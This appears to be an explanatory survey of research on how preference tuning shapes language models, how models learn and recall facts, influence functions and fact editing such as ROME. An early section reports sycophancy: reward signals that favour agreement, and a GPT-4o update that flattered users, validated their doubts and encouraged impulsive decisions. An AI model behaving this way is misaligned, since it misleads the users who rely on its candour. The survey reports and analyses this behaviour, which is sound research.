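In a newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak preference for agreement. They had a model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal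 claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Meta produced both the audit and Community Alignment, with some of the same researchers, so an independent check of that contrast would be useful.

A weak preference in the data can produce a strong one in the model. HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59 percent of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry model. If the base model were equally likely to give either reply, the reward model learned exactly this difference, and β were 5, the tuned model would choose the more agreeable reply 85 percent of the time. This estimate overstates the effect of agreement if the agreeable replies were also better in other ways.

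Replacing human raters with models does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values they thought likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and emphasised them in a model judge's grading instructions. A small model trained to score well with this judge agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played the same values down. When the researchers picked values at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

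### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably helped to change a model that hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

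OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In an invented example of how this could happen, the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply two points above the candid one. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and user feedback has a weight of 0.1, the candid reply leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, even though the primary signal still favours the candid reply by one point.

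OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

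The case shows that a model can please users in tests and still behave in ways its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. Several things also changed at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### From choosing to valuing

Developers often treat a record of what people chose as a record of what they value, which is risky. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than others. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those requests. The raters may still have cared about the environment, since 75 percent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to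 penalise replies that emphasise sustainability even where it is relevant.

The Bradley-Terry model also assigns one score to each reply, as if all raters shared one taste. If 60 raters in 100 prefer a reply that calls inheritance tax fair to one that calls it unfair, the preferred reply scores 0.41 points higher. After tuning with β at 1, an evenly split base model would call the tax fair 60 percent of the time. With β at 5, that would rise to 88 percent, and the view favoured by 40 raters in 100 would appear in only 12 percent of replies. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of amplification in controlled experiments.

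One can defend averaging by arguing that a chatbot needs some default and the most popular reply is a reasonable choice, but the most popular option may lack a majority. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45 percent chance of winning when a participant saw its reply beside up to three others. The choice of raters also matters. When Kirk and colleagues selected a model using only American men's ratings, the rest of the sample tended to get a model they rated lower.

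People's choices in the moment may also differ from what they would say on reflection. Before any conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Afterwards they asked which of these qualities had decided the participants' choice of reply. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may partly explain this. The answers given beforehand aren't necessarily more accurate, since people may say they value facts only because it sounds right. Raters also often lack the means to act on the values they hold. In one of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, crowdworkers who could not look anything up compared corrections with persuasive endorsements of a misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions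 got harder.

Some choices reflect the instructions raters were given. HH-RLHF raters were playing the part of a user, Chatbot Arena voters pick what they like, and Community Alignment raters went through training and attention checks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences help to explain why the preference for agreement varies between the datasets. Raters' explanations can help to show what motivated their choices, and Zhang and colleagues collected one for 44 percent of the comparisons in Community Alignment. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues found that 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one feature their method had detected in that pair, compared with 33 percent for features picked at random from those it had not detected.

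## How does a model learn a fact from text?

Language models fail to learn many of the facts in their training corpora. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested nanochat, a family of small open models, on questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers appear in the pretraining corpus. The models with about 2 billion parameters got only 20 to 25 percent right. A model is more likely to learn a fact if many documents state it, especially in different words.

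### How many documents state the fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of repetition by counting the documents in a corpus that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

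A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. So of every ten documents in these counts, perhaps three or four state the fact.

People who answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that models don't do badly on rare facts just because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus, while both models did badly on questions that had few. Removing the documents cut the corpus by about 30 percent and made the second model slightly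 worse in general, so a little of the drop may not be due to the missing facts.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern with a stricter count. They searched nanochat's corpus of 97 million documents for each question, looked for the answer in the 100 best matches, and had another model check whether each passage answered the question. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. In the smallest models, which have 561 million parameters, accuracy did not rise with the number of documents, and the researchers suggest that these models are too small to memorise the answers. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the smallest models still got only 2 or 3 percent right, while the larger models' scores rose to around 50 percent, so the smallest models may just be bad at answering questions.

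Larger models learn more rare facts, but the gains are slow. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though models of a given size have become much better at reasoning. On the most obscure questions, the strongest models scored only 22 to 28 percent, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

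Li's levels depend mainly on which reference models could answer a question, not on how many documents state the answer. Li also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent and the older Opus 4.6 scored 73.5 percent, and Li attributes most of the gap to the newer model's more frequent refusals. Li is the paper's only author and works at a company called Pine AI, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that failures on rare knowledge persist as models grow.

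### Why the wording has to vary

Facts that appear often also tend to appear in many wordings, so counting documents can't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) separated the two by inventing 100,000 people. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, giving their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The researchers trained models from scratch on the biographies and fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the models the same questions about the other half.

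In a sequel, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model trained on one biography per person, with the six sentences always in the same order, could recite the biographies but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions. Bigger models and longer training did not solve the problem. The share answered rose to over 96 percent with five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in random order.

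One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 and grew up in Princeton. If her biography always gives these facts in that order, "Princeton" always follows her name, her birth date and the same few words. A model can lower its loss by learning to predict "Princeton" from all of those words, but a question about her may contain only her name. If the order varies, her birthplace sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from her name alone. Measurements of the models' internal states fit this explanation. After varied training, a person's details could be read almost entirely from the model's internal state at the name. After training on a single wording, the information was spread over the other words of the biography.

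Models also got better at answering questions about people with only one biography when some other people had several, as celebrities do on the web. Mixing questions into pretraining helped too. Models trained on one biography per person, together with questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half. They seemed to learn the facts in the questions first and then connect them with the biographies.

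The invented biographies are far more uniform than real ones. Their facts are also unrelated, so a reader can't guess one from another, as is often possible with real facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same design for this reason, and cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large models do. If so, seven pages that state a fact in different words should help a model more than one page repeated seven times, which is how often the developers of Olmo 3 repeated some of their best web pages.

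### Learning and forgetting during training

A model usually learns a fact gradually. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) studied this by adding new facts to the training text partway through pretraining. Each time the model read a fact, its probability of stating that fact rose slightly, and some of the gain disappeared between readings.

The forgetting followed a power law, so multiplying the waiting time by a given factor always shrinks what remains by the same proportion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the gain from one document is left after 100 training steps, a quarter after 10,000 and an eighth after a million. A model that reads a fact every 100 steps still has half of the last gain when it reads the fact again, while one that reads it every 10,000 steps has only a quarter. The paper suggests that this could explain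 why models do poorly on rare facts.

Models trained on duplicated text forgot facts faster, which may be one reason deduplication helps. Larger batches slowed the forgetting. Surprisingly, models that had been trained on more text were not noticeably better at learning and retaining new facts.

Models can learn common facts very early in training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They counted a fact as learned when the model first chose the right answer from a list and kept choosing it at later checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned at least 80 percent of the common facts by step 3,000 of the 30,000 steps they examined. Choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing it unaided, so the model might have needed longer to state the facts itself.

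The researchers also got the model to learn some facts sooner by moving documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, from a later stretch of training to an earlier one. Accuracy on those facts rose at the earlier checkpoint, although the model learned some of them only after training on the later text.

### Why "A is B" may not give "B is A"

A model that has learned a fact in one direction may be unable to use it in the other. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented sentences that gave a person's name followed by a description. The models could supply the description from the name, but not the name from the description. The researchers called this the reversal curse.

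*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the reversal curse partly to the direction of training. If a corpus mentions Mara Venn only in the sentence "Mara Venn is the mayor of Oldwick", next-token training raises the probability of "Oldwick" after "Mara Venn is the mayor of". It does not directly raise the probability of "Mara Venn" after "The mayor of Oldwick is", because no sentence in the corpus begins that way.

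In probability theory, the two directions are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(Mara Venn | mayor of Oldwick) = P(mayor of Oldwick | Mara Venn) × P(Mara Venn) / P(mayor of Oldwick)

Someone who knew the three quantities on the right could calculate the one on the left, but next-token training never performs this calculation. In training, the reversed sentence is another string of tokens with its own probabilities.

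The reversal curse largely disappears when the sentence is in the prompt. Given the sentence "Mara Venn is the mayor of Oldwick", a model can usually answer "Who is the mayor of Oldwick?" This weakens the argument that the curse shows an inability to reason about identity, and suggests that the problem lies in how models store and retrieve facts.

Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two such methods on four benchmarks. The methods worked only when training made the model predict the first name in the sentence as well as the second. Measurements of internal states suggested that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact that works both ways.

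The reversal curse is probably less noticeable in everyday use because most famous facts appear on the web in both orders. It is more likely to matter for obscure facts, such as the name of a small town's mayor, which may appear in only one order.

### Conclusions that no document states

Models can sometimes combine scattered statements into a conclusion that appears nowhere in their training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and well-known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. This kind of inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

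A model can make this inference yet fail to draw a much simpler conclusion from one sentence, as in the reversal curse, probably because only the first lowers the training loss. A model that links the unnamed city to what it has already learned about Paris can predict hundreds of distances with one change. Learning that the mayor of Oldwick is Mara Venn does not help the model predict anything in a corpus that only states the fact in the other order.

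In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use facts learned in one language to answer questions in another. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on up to 61 billion tokens of Persian. They removed sentences about 500 chosen facts from some versions of the Persian text. They then had each model choose the right ending for Persian sentences from five options. The wrong options were plausible, such as a country's largest city in place of its capital.

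| Persian text used in training | Share of Persian text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both parts of a fact | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The model trained without any Persian text about the subjects still scored 6 points higher than the English-only model. It chose the right answer in Persian for 39.9 percent of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4 percent of those it got wrong in English. For the English-only model, this gap was only 3 points. Some knowledge therefore seems to carry over from English, but most does not. For subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, accuracy was close to that of a model with no Persian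 training.

A model may also seem to know a fact when it has only made a good guess. When Oji and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong answers with random ones, accuracy for the model that had never read about the subjects in Persian rose from 32.4 to 42.4 percent. A Persian name is often enough for a model to choose an Iranian city over three European ones. Christoph and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could recall facts whose two names never appeared together in the corpus. They attributed this to common answers and to what models learn from related facts, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

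The evidence on grammar is mixed too. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and models trained on the rest still handled such phrases, apparently because they had read related ones. But when Oba and colleagues added invented words to a corpus, models learned the words' grammar only from direct examples, not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some apparent successes may come from local word patterns left in the corpus.

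### Which documents does an answer depend on?

The quickest way to look for the source of an answer is to search the corpus for the same words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open models. It finds stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training text, using an extended version of the index built by Liu and colleagues, and displays the matching documents.

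A long match is good evidence that the words were available to the model, since most ten-token sequences in new human writing do not occur even in a large corpus. It does not show that the model needed the matching document, because 50 other documents that state the fact in different words might have led to the same answer. A reply that paraphrases its source may produce no useful match.

The strictest test is to train the model again without the documents and see whether its answer changes. Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Nadkarni and colleagues retrained OLMo 2 only for the 150 or 500 steps just before it first got certain facts right. When they replaced the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, accuracy on those facts fell, but it was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than a model would get by always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely,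 they had to replace every document that mentioned either part, which was between 17 and 44 percent of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

These results suggest that models also learn facts from documents that don't state them. A page about Paris that never mentions France could still help a model recognise Paris as a capital. Another possibility is that the model had already learned part of each fact before the retrained stretch began. Oji and colleagues avoid this problem for Persian by removing the sentences from the whole Persian corpus. They also found that removing only the sentences with both names was not enough, and they suspect that the model learned some facts by combining neighbouring sentences.

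*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing names throughout a pretraining corpus with placeholders to limit the learning of facts. The software that finds the names missed 10 to 13 percent of them, so some facts probably remained in the training text.

Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different models even when they repeated exactly the same training, because the way the processors shared the work varied randomly. They therefore ran each of their experiments on facts about named entities five times. Removing documents and retraining can also affect answers to other questions. Sindlinger and colleagues found that a model trained without sentences about Warsaw could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw was no longer a strong competing answer.

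### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how the loss on a particular output would change if one training document were given slightly more weight. Researchers use this estimate because they can't retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus.

As in training, a program computes how quickly the loss changes with each parameter, once for the output and once for the training document. The two resulting lists of numbers are called gradients. If they point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more probable also makes the output more probable.

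The program must also take the rest of the corpus into account, because changing some parameters would greatly increase the loss on other documents. The full formula is

influence = g_output · H⁻¹ · g_document

where the two g terms are the gradients and H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over the corpus curves as the parameters change. A high positive score means that giving the document more weight should make the output more probable.

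Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient of its output is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 3) and document B has (2, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives A a score of 2 + 3 = 5 and B a score of 4. Now suppose the loss over the corpus curves ten times as sharply in the second parameter as in the first. Dividing the second term by 10 lowers A's score to 2 + 0.3 = 2.3, while B's score stays at 4. B now has more influence, because A mainly changes the second parameter, where a change of the same size raises the loss over the corpus more.

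For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would contain 49 billion billion numbers, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop before that point, and the common corrections change what the formula estimates.

### Do the estimates find the right documents?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training small models with and without particular material. They selected the cases where only the model trained on the full corpus got the answer right, and listed the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for each case. On one point of grammar, up to 86 percent of these sentences contained the relevant construction, but for facts, at most 35 percent mentioned both names.

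In one of the models, trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the sentences the method ranked as most influential mentioned only one of the two names. The method may have ranked some of these too highly, but others may really have influenced the model, because Nadkarni and colleagues found that documents mentioning only one name contribute to learning. The study trained each version of its models once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger models may give different results.

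In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, although according to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. For reasoning questions, the most influential documents tended to show a procedure for reaching an answer, such as a worked calculation of the same kind. This suggests that the models learned general methods from their training text and did not need to have seen the solution.

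*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several other studies have found only a weak match between influence scores and the effects of removing documents or changing their weight. Some newer work therefore checks the scores by experiment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate which training text shaped particular model components, then changes that text to see whether the components develop differently.

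Even a perfect estimate of one document's influence could be misleading, because many documents in a corpus may state the same fact. If 1,000 documents state that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero. Removing all 1,000 could make a large difference. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies this redundancy as one reason attribution methods perform poorly. Redundancy would also be a problem for proposals to pay writers according to their influence on a model, since everyone who wrote one of those 1,000 documents would receive almost nothing.

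## Where in a model is a learned fact held, and how is it recalled?

A model usually holds a fact in the parameters of several layers, and it starts to recall the fact while processing the name of the person, place or thing the fact is about. Researchers worked this out by blocking, copying and changing parts of models as they completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They can describe the main steps of recall for simple facts about named people, places and things, but they can't yet list the parameters that hold any one of those facts.

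### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in many of these experiments, has 48 layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector without erasing what is already there:

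new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The result is a running vector for each token, which accumulates information from layer to layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it weights that token and every earlier one, then adds information from their vectors to the token's own vector in proportion to the weights. A layer contains many attention heads with separate parameters, so one head might copy information about a first name to the surname after it, while another links a pronoun to the name it refers to.

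The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's running vector into probabilities for the next token. Information about Beats Music that the model computes at the company's name can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries it to the final token.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a store of paired keys and values. The layer compares the running vector x with every key k, and adds the matching values v in proportion to the strength of the match:

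output = Σ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If the result is negative, the pair contributes nothing. Training sets the numbers in both the keys and the values.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains recall with the basketball player Michael Jordan, and a toy version needs only four numbers, standing for "Michael", "Jordan", "basketball" and "Amman". At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", attention has already copied the first name across, so the running vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). The layer has two pairs:

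- The key (1, 1, 0, 0) has the value (0, 0, 3, 0). It also has an offset of −1, of the kind that appears in the fuller formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The match is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
- The key (−1, 1, 0, 0) has the value (0, 0, 0, 3). The match is −1 + 1 = 0.

The layer adds (0, 0, 3, 0), and the vector becomes (1, 1, 3, 0), which now includes basketball. In a sentence about the country, the vector starts as (0, 1, 0, 0), so the player's key gives 0, the country's key gives 1, and the layer adds Amman instead. Each pair maps only from the name to the attribute, which fits the reversal curse.

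To find out what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key most strongly and gave each set to a graduate student to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

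The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring token matched the token that followed the key's best-matching text in at most 3.5 percent of cases. That is thousands of times better than chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the top-scoring token in the layer's combined output was not the top-scoring token of any individual pair. A real layer therefore usually combines many pairs to produce its output, unlike the toy layer, where a single pair supplies a single fact.

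### From the name to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall through a whole model. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 sentences each, using only sentences that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

Recall begins at "Music", the last token of the name and the only one that can attend to all of it. Attention can't reach later tokens, so the vector at this point doesn't indicate that the sentence will be about ownership. The early and middle feed-forward layers add many attributes of the company at once, whether or not they are relevant to the rest of the sentence.

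The researchers measured this by converting the vector at the end of each name into its 50 highest-scoring tokens, then checking how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, the tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early feed-forward layers at the name cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30 percent.

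Meanwhile, the last token, "by", collects information about the relation from the words "is owned". Blocking, over several neighbouring layers, its attention to the words outside the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. In somewhat later layers, "by" takes information from the vector at "Music", and blocking that connection lowered the probability by up to 60 percent.

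This last step does more than copy the answer from the name's vector. When attention supplied the answer, it raised that answer to first place from an average rank of about 1,000th among the tokens favoured by the name's own vector. This happened in at least one layer for 68 percent of the GPT-2 sentences. The feed-forward layers at the last token did the same for 31 percent, sometimes after attention had already done it. In about 30 percent of the GPT-2 cases, an attention head's own parameters linked the subject with the answer, so feed-forward layers are not the only place where models hold facts.

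How much each part contributes also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers were important for facts in GPT-type models, while facts were concentrated more in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Geva and colleagues caution that their method of converting vectors into tokens is approximate, particularly in early layers.

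### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already tried to find where a fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the model three times:

1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every intermediate vector.
2. In the second run they add random noise to the tokens of the name, so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
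3. In the third run they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the noise cuts GPT-J's probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for one sentence about the Space Needle. A saved vector that restores most of the lost probability must carry information about the answer.

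Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts at the last token of the subject's name.

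They tested this conclusion with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which rewrites one fact in one layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the layer's typical key for the Space Needle, k*, by averaging over many short texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W, the matrix that holds the layer's values:

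new W = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*)

For the Space Needle's key, the second term changes the output from Wk* to exactly v*. For any other key k, the change is scaled by uᵀk / uᵀk*, which measures how much k overlaps with k*. If u were k* and all keys had length one, a key with an overlap of 0.1 would get a tenth of the change. ROME reduces such side effects by calculating u from k* and a sample of Wikipedia text, so that the edit mostly avoids directions common in other keys.

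In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. With ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the rate was 99.6 percent, but only 47.2 percent when the question was rephrased. Meng and colleagues report that, on a separate set of invented facts, ROME edits carried over to other wordings and didn't change answers about similar subjects, while each competing method failed at one or the other.

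### A successful edit does not show where the fact was

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best in the layer where it is stored, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit. But in every layer they tried except the last, editing with ROME achieved on average over 96 percent of the maximum possible increase in the new answer's probability.

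At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that causal tracing had linked more strongly to that layer. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information appears, but it did not help in choosing where to edit.

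A plausible explanation is that every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can add enough "Paris" to outweigh the "Seattle" that other layers still supply. The original fact may then remain in the model even though the edit overrides it.

Edits also tend to leave related facts unchanged. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France and visitors would pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts like these consistently. The edits may still have hit their targets, because the model may also store the Space Needle's country separately from its city. But changing one entry is different from changing what a person would call a belief about the Space Needle's location.

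Newer results also count against the idea that each fact is held in a single layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 correctly completed prompts for each of two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". They fed the other layers information about a different person, such as Bill Gates.

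Processing at the name required about five layers on average in Llama and seven in Qwen, and these layers were often not adjacent. This processing was usually complete early, on average by around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But in 44.5 percent of the Llama cases, the finished vector was not enough to produce the answer if the earlier layers held information about the other person. In about 80 percent of cases, the researchers also found a different set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could do the same job.

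This redundancy may help explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works because it intervenes at a stage that recall has to pass through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. Their search did not try every combination of layers, so it probably missed some routes. They also don't know whether a model normally uses the deeper routes or only does so when an experimenter disrupts the usual one.

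These experiments cover a narrow kind of knowledge. Hase, Hochman and the 2023 team led by Geva all used CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements that Meng and colleagues created, and kept only the statements that the model already completed correctly. The results provide little evidence about how models recall events, procedures or arguments, or about what goes wrong when recall fails.

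### Why models spread facts out

In the toy layer, each concept had its own number in the running vector. Real models represent far more concepts than they have numbers or neurons (the components that each measure the match with one key). They do this through superposition, representing each concept as a direction that involves many numbers and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

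This works because long lists of numbers can represent a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Vectors of 4,096 numbers can point in at most 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another. But two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, where 1 means they are identical. Among the roughly 5 billion pairs formed by 100,000 random directions, on average fewer than one would overlap by more than 0.1.

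Features stored in superposition interfere with each other. If 100 other features are active at full strength, their small overlaps with a given direction typically add up to √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. A feature with a strength of 1 stands out against that background. With 4,000 active features, the background would be about 1 and the signal would be hard to pick out. Superposition is therefore useful only if few features are active at a time. This is a realistic condition, since a sentence about Michael Jordan rarely involves tax law or volcanoes.

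Superposition means that a single fact depends on many neurons, each of which also takes part in many unrelated facts. Training also doesn't confine a fact to one place, because each step can adjust the parameters of every layer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact when the model uses it for different tasks.

Interference could also help explain why models do badly on rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats recall as picking out a signal from noise, where the signal is stronger for topics that appear more often in the training text and larger models have more room. This account predicted that accuracy on questions about scholarly references would follow an S-shaped curve as model size and topic frequency increase. Below a certain combination of the two, models produce references that only look right. Above it,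 they improve steadily and then level off. The curve explained about 60 percent of the variation across 16 models and also held across a wider set of 38. This fit is compatible with superposition but is not direct evidence of it, since other limits on storage could produce a similar curve.

### Two circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features instead in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, by training a second network to imitate its feed-forward layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They labelled features by reading the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.

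One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed Texas also contributed.

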